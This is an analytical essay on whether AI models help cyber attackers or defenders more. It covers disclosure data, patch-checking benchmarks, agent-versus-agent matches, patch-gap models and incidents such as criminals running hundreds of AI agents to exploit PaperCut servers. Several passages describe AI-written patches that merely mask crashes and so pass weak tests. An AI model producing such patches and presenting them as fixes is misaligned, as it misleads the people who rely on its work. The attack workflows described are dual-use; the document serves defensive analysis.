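The organizations with Mythos more than doubled their monthly disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, adding about 36 flaws to a starting average of 29. Trivial bugs don't explain the increase, because disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. But part of the gap dates from February, when Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the public outside China. Accounting for that release reduces the estimated effect of Mythos from about 120% to 63%. The increase relative to the firms outside China was only about 40% and statistically weak, though that comparison ended before disclosures rose most.

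Mythos probably left plenty of flaws in these organizations' products for people without it to find. After the launch, reports from outside researchers roughly tripled, from 18 to 54 a month for the average organization. Some of these researchers may have had Mythos through their employers, but reports by people with no stated employer also tripled. The increase came from newcomers. Established researchers who had worked only on these products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch, and more in other companies' software.

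In Mosk's results on attacks, the share of disclosed flaws that attackers were already exploiting fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large firms outside China. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to the large firms outside China. Both before and after the launch, the organizations disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

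The share of disclosed flaws that are zero-days can fall even if attackers keep every zero-day they have. If an organization's products have four zero-days among 400 disclosed flaws, the share is 1%. If it then finds and discloses 800 more flaws that nobody was exploiting, the share drops to a third of 1%. Mosk calls this dilution. If defenders were finding zero-days before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should fall too.

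That may still happen. Before the program began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used by September. Together, the 13 organizations have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in six months. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak because it includes only eight flaws in their products that attackers exploited within three months. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also tends to appear late, at a median of 175 days after disclosure, while the median for the 13 organizations is the day of disclosure. Mosk describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established."

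Anthropic chose the participants, which are among the world's largest software makers and have large security teams. A small company with the same model might find as many flaws but fix far fewer. Mosk found that the large companies repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, but he could observe only disclosed flaws. The program's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the 13 organizations' disclosures rose by only about 470 a month. Many flaws may therefore have been waiting for a fix, and an attacker can still use a flaw that the defender has found but not fixed. Mosk also has no data on whether users installed the patches.

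### When new code brings new flaws

In his email about the kernel's new rule, Peisach asked whether it could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs. That is true of a program nobody changes, but the kernel's developers add new code all the time, and some of it has new flaws.

Suppose each monthly release adds 100 flaws, half of them easy and half hard, as in the earlier example. If each side scans every release once, the attacker gains about 9 zero-days a month, or 108 a year, even though the defender finds 82% of what the attacker finds. If the defender scans each release ten times and the attacker still scans once, the total falls to about 21 a year. If both scan ten times, the total is about 136. Overlap slows the arrival of new zero-days but can't stop it unless defenders also find nearly all the hard flaws.

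Finding the same flaws as attackers helps defenders most before a release, because, as Schneier pointed out, there are no copies in use to repair. This is true even for open-source projects that discuss new code in public, because a flaw in a proposed change does no harm until people run it.

When a stronger model comes out, some flaws in deployed code that were hard to find become easy for attackers and defenders to find at the same time. Defenders then have to scan the old code again, including parts where earlier models found no flaws.

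## What it costs each side to check a model's output

Once a model has found a flaw, an attacker can ask it for an exploit and a defender can ask it for a patch. The model may get either one wrong, so both sides have to check its work before they rely on it. Checking takes time and money and carries risk, and this burden is usually much smaller for the exploit than for the patch.

### Two checks on the same flaw

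Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications, once had a flaw that let any user delete another user's project. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used this flaw in a test of AI agents. An attacker can check an exploit for it by logging in as one user, sending the command to delete another user's project, and seeing whether the project is gone. If it is still there, the attacker changes the exploit and tries again.

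The patch adds a few words to one line of code, so that the program deletes a project only if it belongs to the user's organization. To check the patch, a defender reruns the exploit, which should now fail. The defender must also check that the server still runs, people can still register and log in, and owners can still delete their own projects. Even then, the defender has tested the patch against only one exploit. Zhang and colleagues note that testing against many exploits would give more confidence, but someone would have to write those exploits.

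Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) note in *CWE-bench*, as Chismon does, that a working exploit proves itself when it runs. A patch is harder to judge. In their example, a file server has several functions that build a file's location from what the user types, and some of them can reach files outside the shared folder. A defender has to fix all of those functions and can't switch off downloads to do it, because the server exists to provide them.

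A patch can also stop an exploit without removing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program passes 15 or more values to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. In one situation the compiler counted wrongly and didn't pack them, so another part of mruby treated an ordinary value as a list, read the wrong memory and crashed. An AI agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported crash but didn't correct the compiler's counting. Similar commands could still crash mruby elsewhere, and if the first value was a list, the program ran with the wrong values without warning.

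To catch such patches, Shen and colleagues collected dozens of variants of each crashing input, along with harmless inputs. They then compared each patched program's output with that of a correctly repaired version. They tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. On average, 83% of the patches stopped the original crash, but only 45% passed every test. For the best agent, the figures were 97% and 59%.

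The patches rarely caused new memory errors on harmless inputs. More often they changed what the program did. About a quarter led to a wrong output, and a fifth failed the project's own tests. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary flaws. But their tests also missed some bad patches. They checked the best agent's successful patches by hand and found that 7% left part of the flaw in place.

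### What a retry is worth

Repeated attempts can make up for a model's low success rate if each output can be tested easily and reliably. If each exploit a model writes has a 5% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can test them all has a 64% chance of finding at least one working exploit in 20 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100.

Retries help a defender less if the tests accept bad patches. Suppose half of a model's patches are correct, 30% are wrong but pass the tests, and 20% fail. A defender who retries until a patch passes will need 1.25 attempts on average, but the chance that the accepted patch is correct is 50 in 80, or 63%, however large the budget. If better tests reduced the wrong patches that pass to 5% of all patches, an accepted patch would be correct 91% of the time, and the defender would need 1.8 attempts on average.

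The agents in PatchBench were in a similar position, because they had the crashing input but not the stricter tests. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) found that a larger budget helped much more when an agent had to find a flaw and make the program crash. Removing a $10 spending limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at this task from 40% to 66%. Its success rate at patching flaws that the researchers pointed out rose only from 84% to 86%, though there was also less room for improvement.

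But real attempts are not independent. Shi and colleagues found that a model that failed once usually failed again in the same way. Retrying with an explanation of why the last attempt had failed raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate at the whole task from 34% to 41%. A good test is therefore useful for showing why an attempt failed as well as whether it did.

In CWE-bench, agents had an hour to find and repair flaws planted in real programs, without hints about the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of single attempts, and in 79% of tasks at least one of its four attempts was correct. But a defender benefits from the extra attempts only if it can tell which patch is correct. The researchers could tell because they had written exploits and tests for every planted flaw and reviewed them by hand. A company looking for unknown flaws in its own code has no such exploits or tests. PatchBench's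 strictest check has the same limitation, since it requires a correct repair to compare with.

Defenders can still build better tests than most of them have now. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, examined patches that had passed every automatic check. Human reviewers found mistakes in 38% of those by Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, but in only 16% of those by Team Atlanta's specialized system. Another team, Shellphish, had no incorrect patches, probably in part because its system ran each patched program on random inputs for five minutes before accepting the patch. The more accurate systems typically tested each patch with several exploits or random inputs, or had a model review it.

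Where such tests are missing, an engineer has to review the patch, and a cheaper model doesn't lower the cost of the engineer's time. Suppose an exploit costs $1,000 in computing and $10 to test, while a patch costs $10 in computing and $200 to review.

| | Cost of an exploit | Cost of a patch | Exploit cost ÷ patch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $1,010 | $210 | 4.8 |
| Computing becomes ten times cheaper | $110 | $201 | 0.5 |
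| Better tests also cut review time by 90% | $110 | $21 | 5.2 |

Although both sides have the same model at the same price throughout, the fall in computing costs shifts the ratio almost ninefold toward attack, and the better tests shift it back.

### Twenty-three matches with one model

For *Cybersecurity AI*, Francesco Balassone and colleagues used one model, Claude Sonnet 4, as both attacker and defender. They ran 23 matches, in each of which two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had 15 minutes and two agents, one to protect its own machine and one to break into the opponent's. This produced 46 results for each role.

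| Outcome | Number of 46 | Share | Difference from the break-in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | Significant (p = 0.02) |
| Defender patched a flaw and service stayed up | 11 | 23.9% | Not significant (p = 0.81) |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% | Not significant (p = 0.21) |

Defense looks clearly easier than attack if any patch counts as success, but the advantage disappears once the defender also has to keep the machine working. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and interrupted the service.

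The results are too few to show whether attack and defense were equally hard. The comparison that requires only a patch and uninterrupted service is consistent with anything from a 14-point lead for defense to a 22-point lead for attack. Attackers failed to enter 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those (15.2% of the 46) count as a complete defense, because on the other 26 the defender had patched nothing or the service had suffered.

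The match-by-match results also give little sign that the patches kept attackers out. Attackers broke into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and five of the 21 others (24%). The patches probably didn't cause the higher rate. Some machines may have had flaws that were easy for both sides to find, and some attackers may have got in before the patch or through another flaw.

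Twelve matches ended in draws. In 10 of the other 11, the teams had captured equally valuable files, or none, so the team whose service had stayed up longer won. Patches can't have caused every outage, since neither team had patched anything in two of those 10 matches.

The defenders had an important advantage because they had the password to an administrator account with full control of the machine, while attackers had only its network address. But the short time limit hurt attackers who needed several steps. Balassone and colleagues didn't control how difficult the machines were, and people sometimes had to step in when an agent got stuck or lost focus. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. The researchers also develop CAI, the software that ran the agents, and they end by urging defenders to adopt it. The trial is unusual in having an attacker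 and a defender work on the same machine, but its platform closed in June 2025, so nobody can repeat it there with newer models.

### Scoring attack and repair on the same flaws

Several benchmarks have the same model attack and repair the same flaws, though not in a live contest.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (2025) | OpenAI o3 | 47.5% exploited | 90% |
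| EVMbench (February 2026) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 71% exploited | 41.5% |
| CyberGym-E2E (June 2026) | GPT-5.4 | 67.9% found and made to crash | 87.1% |

BountyBench tests AI agents on 40 software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the attack and repair tests, the agents received a description of the flaw, and a repair had to stop one exploit and leave the program working. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming agents were much better at repair than at attack, while the agents Zhang and colleagues built were about equally good at both. Finding a flaw without help was much harder. The best agent did so in only 12.5% of cases, though the models tested are now old.

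Results from EVMbench, which tests AI agents on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), suggest the opposite. An attack succeeds if it drains a contract's funds, which a computer can verify from the balance. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) attributes the high attack scores to this clear goal, because agents can keep trying until the money is gone. Agents that looked for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one, and those that wrote patches had trouble keeping the contracts fully functional.

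In EVMbench, too, OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether an agent is right when it reports a flaw that the human auditors did not list. The list itself contains mistakes, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, which found at least four flaws labeled high severity that nobody could exploit in practice.

The repair score in CyberGym-E2E covers flaws that the researchers had pointed out to the model, along with an input that triggered the crash. When GPT-5.4 had to do everything itself, it found a flaw, crashed the program and wrote an accepted patch in 65.9% of cases. Finding the flaw was therefore the hard part, and when the model found one, it nearly always went on to write an accepted patch. But the test was easier than real life for both attackers and defenders. Attackers need an exploit that does more than crash a program, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge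 that some accepted patches only covered up the crash. They advise developers to treat AI-written patches as candidates for review.

Agents score higher at repair than at attack in BountyBench and CyberGym-E2E partly because the repair tests are lenient. PatchBench's best agent, which used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have scored 97% if a patch only had to stop one crash. Under stricter tests it scored 59%, which is lower than GPT-5.4's attack score in CyberGym-E2E. The two benchmarks use different flaws, so this comparison can't show which task is easier.

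DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whole systems rather than single models. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems had to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of those 54. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), people checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, because a patch can stop the exploit and pass the tests but still be wrong.

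CWE-bench has no attack scores, but it includes GLM-5.3, the model that broke into Firefox. GLM-5.3 came last of 11 agents, with 42% of its single repair attempts correct. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached 58% at four cents per attempt. A defender with only GLM-5.3 would benefit from downloading a second model for repairs.

### Tests with only one side

Defenders also have to detect attacks, and false alarms create problems of their own. GreyNoise, the security company that published *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops*, has an index that accounts for false alarms. In its largest category, a model is given one recorded attack and writes a rule to detect others like it. The rule gains points for catching the same exploit in other forms and loses points for flagging a harmless copy or unrelated traffic. The other tasks are writing rules that recognize malicious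 files and tracing an attack to its source.

By November 11, 2026, GreyNoise had tested 46 models on 145 problems. Grok 4.5 had the highest overall score, 71.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.9% with refusals, which made up 16.5% of its attempts, counted as failures. It would have led with 74.2% if they had not been counted that way. The best score for rules about malicious files was 58.4%.

The index shows that defensive work can also be tested quickly and automatically, at least where someone has collected the right data. GreyNoise had spent eight years recording and labeling attacks on its own sensors. Few companies have such a collection, so most can't easily tell a good rule from a bad one before they use it. GreyNoise sells threat data, and it has no attack scores to compare with these results.

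The best-known recent test covers only the attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and a design that had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

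This is strong evidence of what an attacker can do with the model, but it doesn't measure the balance between attack and defense, because no defender used the model to search the network for weaknesses beforehand or to watch for the intruder. The AI Security Institute had said earlier in 2026 that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Without such penalties, a failed attempt uses up only computing time, while on a monitored network it may also reveal the attacker.

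A test of the balance would run the same attack against the network as it stands, after a defender has used the model to harden it, and again with the model also monitoring the hardened network. It would have to count the outages and false alarms the defender caused as well as the break-ins, because a defender could otherwise get a perfect score by switching the network off.

### Who pays for false reports

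An attacker whose model reports a flaw that doesn't exist can try to exploit it on a private copy of the program, fail, and move on. Software maintainers also have to handle mistakes from other people's models. Many projects and companies run bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reports are often unclear or incomplete, so checking them takes a lot of manual work, and the correspondence can last weeks or months.

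Curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, was among the projects worst affected by false reports. In July 2025 project leader Daniel Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, and that about 20% looked like AI slop. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, usually for between half an hour and three hours each. At a total of 3.5 working hours per report, the team would spend 70 hours reading reports for every genuine vulnerability. A reporter with a chatbot could produce a false report in minutes and had a chance of a reward.

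Stenberg ended curl's bounty payments at the end of January 2026 to remove that incentive. The reports soon improved anyway. By April he was describing a flood of security reports that took up hours of his day, but they contained less slop and many were very good. Linux kernel developers saw the same change.

When a larger share of reports is correct, maintainers spend less time reading per real flaw, but their total reading time can still rise if more reports arrive. Suppose a project used to receive 100 reports a year, 5% of them correct, and now receives 300, 15% of them correct. If each report takes 3.5 hours to read, the reading time per real flaw falls from 70 hours to about 23. But the total reading time rises from 350 hours to 1,050, and the maintainers have 45 flaws to fix instead of five.

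Maintainers can avoid much of the reading by asking for a working exploit with each report, since they can then use the same easy check as the attacker, which is to run the exploit. Models can also help companies reproduce reports. BountyBench's exploit task represents this work, and the best agent of 2025 succeeded in 67.5% of cases. The exploit has to stay private until users have the fix. It proves that the flaw is real, but someone still has to write and check the patch.

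## Who can act first on what the model finds

A defender who has found a flaw and checked the patch still has to get the patch onto every machine that runs the program. An attacker can use the same flaw on any machine that doesn't have the patch yet.

### From discovery to installation

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) divides the life of a flaw into stages. Programmers release a program that contains the flaw, and somebody later discovers it. An honest finder tells the program's maker, who usually publishes a description and a fix together. People who run the program then install the fix, while attackers who have read the description try to break in first. If a criminal finds the flaw first, there is an earlier stage in which a few people exploit it before the maker knows it exists.

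The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on the systems that need it. During this time, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Anyone who read the patch for Lunary, for example, could infer that the old version let users delete other people's projects. Keeping the source code secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the compiled program to see what changed.

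Attackers used to need time and skill to turn knowledge of a flaw into a working exploit. Rescorla cites an earlier study that found break-ins stay fairly rare while attackers have only a description of the flaw, then rise sharply once somebody releases a tool that exploits it. An AI model that can write such a tool from the patch removes most of the delay.

### How many systems are still exposed

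Suppose that every 30 days, half of the systems that still lack a patch install it. After 30 days half of them are exposed, after 60 days a quarter, and so on. If attackers need E days to build an exploit and half of the remaining systems install the patch every H days, the share still exposed when the exploit arrives is

0.5^(E/H)

If attackers need 22 days to build an exploit and the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, 60% of systems are still exposed when the exploit is ready. A model that makes both processes ten times faster leaves that share unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio of the two times. But if the exploit takes only 4 hours and the halving time falls only to 15 days, 99% of systems are exposed.

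| | Exploit ready after | Half install every | Exposed when the exploit arrives | Average time a system is exposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 22 days | 30 days | 60% | 26 days |
| Both ten times faster | 2.2 days | 3 days | 60% | 2.6 days |
| Unequal speed-up | 4 hours | 15 days | 99% | 21 days |

Equal access therefore cancels out in this race only if the model speeds up both processes by the same factor. In the last row, the model makes exploit writing 132 times faster and installation twice as fast. That difference is plausible. If half of the 30 days it takes to install a patch were spent waiting for approval and for a night when the system can be switched off, a model that did everything else instantly would still leave 15 days. Exploit writing involves little waiting of that kind. To bring the share back to 60% against a 4-hour exploit, half of the remaining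 unpatched systems would have to install the patch every five and a half hours.

The last column gives a different impression, because the average system is exposed for less time in the third row than in the first. Which column matters more depends on how quickly attackers can move from one target to the next. An attacker who breaks into one company a day benefits from a long period of exposure, while one who can attack hundreds in an afternoon cares mainly about how many are exposed at the start.

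The formula assumes that users can install the patch as soon as attackers can read it. Firefox users can't, because Mozilla publishes fixes in its public code before it releases the new version. An exploit that takes 12 hours to build can therefore be ready while every user is still exposed.

### Rescorla's case against publishing fixes

Rescorla asked whether someone who finds a flaw should report it. If the finder reports it, attackers learn about it from the fix and break into the systems of people who haven't installed it. If the finder says nothing, attackers may never discover the flaw. But an attacker might discover it and exploit it privately for a while before it becomes public and the same break-ins follow anyway.

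Let C_pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow publication, C_priv the cost of those during private exploitation, and p the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the public break-ins would cost $10 million and the private ones $2 million, reporting the flaw costs $10 million for certain, while staying silent has an expected cost of $12 million times p, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Reporting is then better only if p is above 83%. Rescorla thought private exploitation probably did less damage than public exploitation, since fewer people take part in it, so p would have to be high for reporting to be the better choice.

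Eric Rescorla doubted that finding security holes was a good idea. In four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, he found no statistically clear decline in the rate at which people discovered flaws as the programs aged. If the supply of flaws barely shrinks as people find them, it must be large, so two people are unlikely to find the same one.

Anderson reports that the economists Arora, Telang and Xu answered Rescorla by arguing for faster disclosure or for making software companies more liable for flaws. Both measures aim to shorten the delay, which Rescorla treats as fixed in his formula. In an email thread named after the paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Ariel Waissbein argued that the main benefit comes later, when security researchers study the flaws and learn to prevent a whole class of them. Rescorla's calculation, which covers one flaw at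 a time, omits that benefit.

Benjamin Franz objected to counting flaws as if they were alike. He wrote that one major exploit can do as much damage as thousands or even millions of minor ones, so the average rate of discovery is a poor measure of damage. He thought there were too many unknowns for any firm conclusion, but that uncertainty would be an equally strong objection to the usual practice of publishing fixes.

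Another participant warned of a worm, a program that spreads by itself, built on a flaw that nobody had patched. Rescorla replied that people install patches so slowly that a worm released five days after the fix would be nearly as bad. If half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every 30 days, the formula above gives 89% still exposed on the fifth day.

The reply that bears most on AI came from Thor Lancelot Simon, quoted in Wash's *Re* (2004). Simon suggested that whether two people find the same flaws depends on a "critical mass of interest," which he linked to ideas about where to look. Rescorla's estimate of p depends on people searching independently, and he acknowledged that if everyone found flaws in the same order, somebody else would soon find an unreported one.

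People who run the same AI model come much closer to that case. Rescorla's condition is equivalent to a minimum ratio of C_priv, the damage from private exploitation, to C_pub.

| Chance that an attacker also finds the flaw | Private damage needed to justify reporting it |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's 2017 estimate for one year) | 16.5 times the public damage |
| 20% (upper estimate by Herr, Schneier and Morris) | 4 times |
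| 68% (overlap between two scans with GLM-5.3) | 0.47 times |
| 90% | 0.11 times |

The first two figures cover rediscovery by anyone within a year, and the third comes from a single small program, so they aren't strictly comparable. They still show how important it is whether different people find the same flaws. When Linux developers receive several reports of the same flaw on the same day, it makes little sense to keep it secret in the hope that nobody else will find it.

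AI also strengthens the case for silence, because it raises C_pub. Attackers who can turn a patch into an exploit within hours reach more systems before the owners install the patch. But as p approaches 100%, reporting becomes the better choice even if private exploitation would do only slight damage. Shared models therefore weaken the case for silence overall, and make slow installation more harmful to everyone who needs the published fix.

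### PaperCut

The maker of PaperCut, a program schools and offices use to manage their printers, published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. Four days later, an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on it. GreyNoise, which was watching the attacker's server through its own sensors, reconstructed the timeline.

The attacker began at 14:45 UTC on August 31 by downloading the advisory and the unpatched and patched versions of the software. AI agents compared the versions, wrote exploits and tested them on a private network. At 18:39, less than four hours later, they broke into a real server in Australia. The agents used a DeepSeek model with Codex, OpenAI's software for running programming agents, but no OpenAI model.

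The following morning the attacker sent out hundreds of agents. They got into 11 organizations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of September 2 they had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise identified 395 of the victims by name.

All of the victims could have protected themselves by installing a patch that existed before this attacker started, so none of them needed a better model. The attacker also lost few targets by waiting four days. If half of the servers still exposed had been patched every 30 days, 91% would still have been open on the fourth day, compared with more than 99% in the first few hours. In such a case, writing exploits faster matters less than being able to attack hundreds of servers at once before their owners react.

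The four days also don't measure how quickly attackers in general can act. According to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, someone was already exploiting the flaws when PaperCut issued the patches. GreyNoise told SC Media that agents did the overwhelming majority of the work on their own, with a few apparent human interruptions.

Getting into the print server is only the first step toward controlling an organization's network. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of only 12 victims' networks. The fastest takeover took five minutes, and one at an American high school took seven. One of the attacker's routes relied on flaws from 2021 that the victims had not patched. At another target, a Cloudflare web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests before they reach a server, stopped the attack. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary security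 measures still work against AI agents.

They do, but the figure of 12 overstates how well. The attacker left many of the servers alone for days after breaking in, so nobody knows how many of the other networks would have resisted the attack. The agents had also collected login details at 280 of the 440 servers, which the attacker could use later or sell. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the aim was to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to other criminals.

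The agents also made mistakes. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the compromised servers were in countries on the list. Such an error may get a criminal into trouble at home, but it did not interrupt the campaign.

### PHP

In the PaperCut case, the patch came out before the attacker acted. The order was less favorable to defenders with PHP, which a large share of websites use, even though defenders had found the flaws with AI. Two serious flaws had been in PHP's code for years when an August 2026 audit, paid for by OpenAI, used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI found the problem before attackers did.

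PHP's developers released the fixes on October 21, after details had leaked ahead of the planned date. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that Amazon's honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers, recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, when they were still supposed to be secret. Others followed in the hours before the release, and they differed enough that Amazon suspects more than one attacker. Nobody knows whether these early attempts would have worked on a real system.

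Amazon also doesn't know where the first attacker got the information. It may have leaked, or someone with a similar model may have found the same flaws independently, as happens with the Linux kernel. In either case, the defenders' lead of about two months didn't help website owners while it lasted, because they had no patch to install. Early access to a model, as under Project Glasswing, can have the same problem if finding flaws takes much less time than releasing fixes.

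New exploits appeared within hours of the release. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that evening. Amazon concluded that the usual deadlines of seven or 30 days for patching critical flaws in internet-connected systems are outdated, and that companies should measure their patching times in hours.

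Yet by October 22 nobody had confirmed a break-in. The company behind Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites, had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and seen no successful attack on the more than five million sites it protects. Such a firewall can stop an attack on a site whose owner has not installed the patch. Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, which led to a breach of a network connected to the US government. The number of attempts was a poor guide to the number of victims, and the first day's count of victims was too low.

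The danger may last longer on neglected sites. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP.

### How fast the two sides were before

Attackers were getting faster well before 2026. Google's security company Mandiant measures the average time between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. That average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means exploitation came before the patch, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says this now happens routinely.

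An average can be negative even if most exploitation comes after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 100 days before it. The average is −1 day, although patching within a week would have protected against nine of the ten. The figure also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. It does show that attackers rely much more on early exploitation than they did in 2018.

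AI can't explain most of that change, because nearly all of the fall had taken place by 2024, long before models could build sophisticated exploits by themselves. Skilled groups could also move within hours without the models of 2026. Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported that groups linked to China were trying to exploit a flaw called React2Shell within hours of its publication in December 2025. The PaperCut attack differed in that the attacker used a widely available model to match that pace and then attacked hundreds of organizations in parallel.

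Figures for how quickly fixes are installed are less reliable. Claw Times, a small news site, cites a 2025 report by the security company Edgescan that puts the average time to fix a serious known flaw at 74 days. It adds that companies with more than 1,000 employees never fix 45% of the flaws in their systems. These numbers are secondhand and depend on which companies Edgescan examined and which flaws it counted. Taken at face value, a 74-day average corresponds to half of the remaining unpatched systems installing a fix every 51 days. At that rate, 74% of systems would still be exposed to an exploit that takes 22 days, not counting flaws that are never fixed.

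Rescorla described the same delay in patching in 2004, when many machines stayed vulnerable for months. He noted that people patched faster when a worm was spreading, so how quickly they install patches depends partly on how frightened they are.

### When patches cause outages

A patch can stop an important system from working, and Anderson cites a study by Leung which found that many customers are rational to delay patching for this reason. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 outage on the day it comes out, but only a 0.5% chance a week later, when other users have found the problems. Waiting a week saves $1,500 on average. If a break-in would cost $500,000, waiting is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a break-in.

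That was a reasonable bet when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit. If they need only hours, the added risk may be well above 0.3 points for a server that anyone can reach over the internet, but still close to zero for a machine that outsiders can't reach.

In November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had an outage that officials blamed on patching. It disrupted the agency's internal network for classified messages for three days, and many employees had to come in late or stay home. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that after patches to PHP, some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported the same explanation from several other sources. Two people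 told Matishak that intelligence work at the agency's Georgia site had not suffered.

Microsoft, online banking and air travel also had failures at about the same time, but officials said that the NSA's trouble was unconnected to them and was not the result of a cyberattack. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes reports that banks also traced outages to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI, but those reports did not come from officials. Nextgov, which published *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), attributed the nationwide halt to flights to old technology.

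Even in the NSA case, it is uncertain whether AI or haste played a role. Matishak (2026) wrote in an earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw. Clayton blamed the patching but did not mention its speed in the remarks quoted. If the agency was installing the fixes from October 21, it was doing so almost four weeks after their release. The case shows that patching can bring down an important network, but it is weak evidence that patching within hours would be worse than patching within weeks.

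More organizations will have to make this choice more often if models keep finding flaws at the present rate. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave," a rush of updates across all their technology. If each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 20 a year can expect one outage every ten years, while one that installs 400 can expect two a year. Companies can sustain faster patching only if they also get better at testing updates and undoing bad ones.

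### Attacks in the fall of 2026

Fixes surged well before any visible surge in attacks. Martin noted this gap in September, and it remained on November 3, when Martin (2026) reported on the NCSC's annual review in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Linux kernel developers alone had patched more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

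Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The statements are less contradictory than they look, because the earlier ones compared all exploitation with the number of newly discovered flaws, while the later one counted AI-assisted attacks, some of which may have replaced manual ones. Victims also take time to notice and report a break-in, so an increase that began in September might not be apparent until November.

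Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers' tools are easy to detect, so they may show up in reports more often than a quieter human attacker would. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The rise therefore comes from attackers using AI to work through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix, not from the thousands of flaws that models have recently found.

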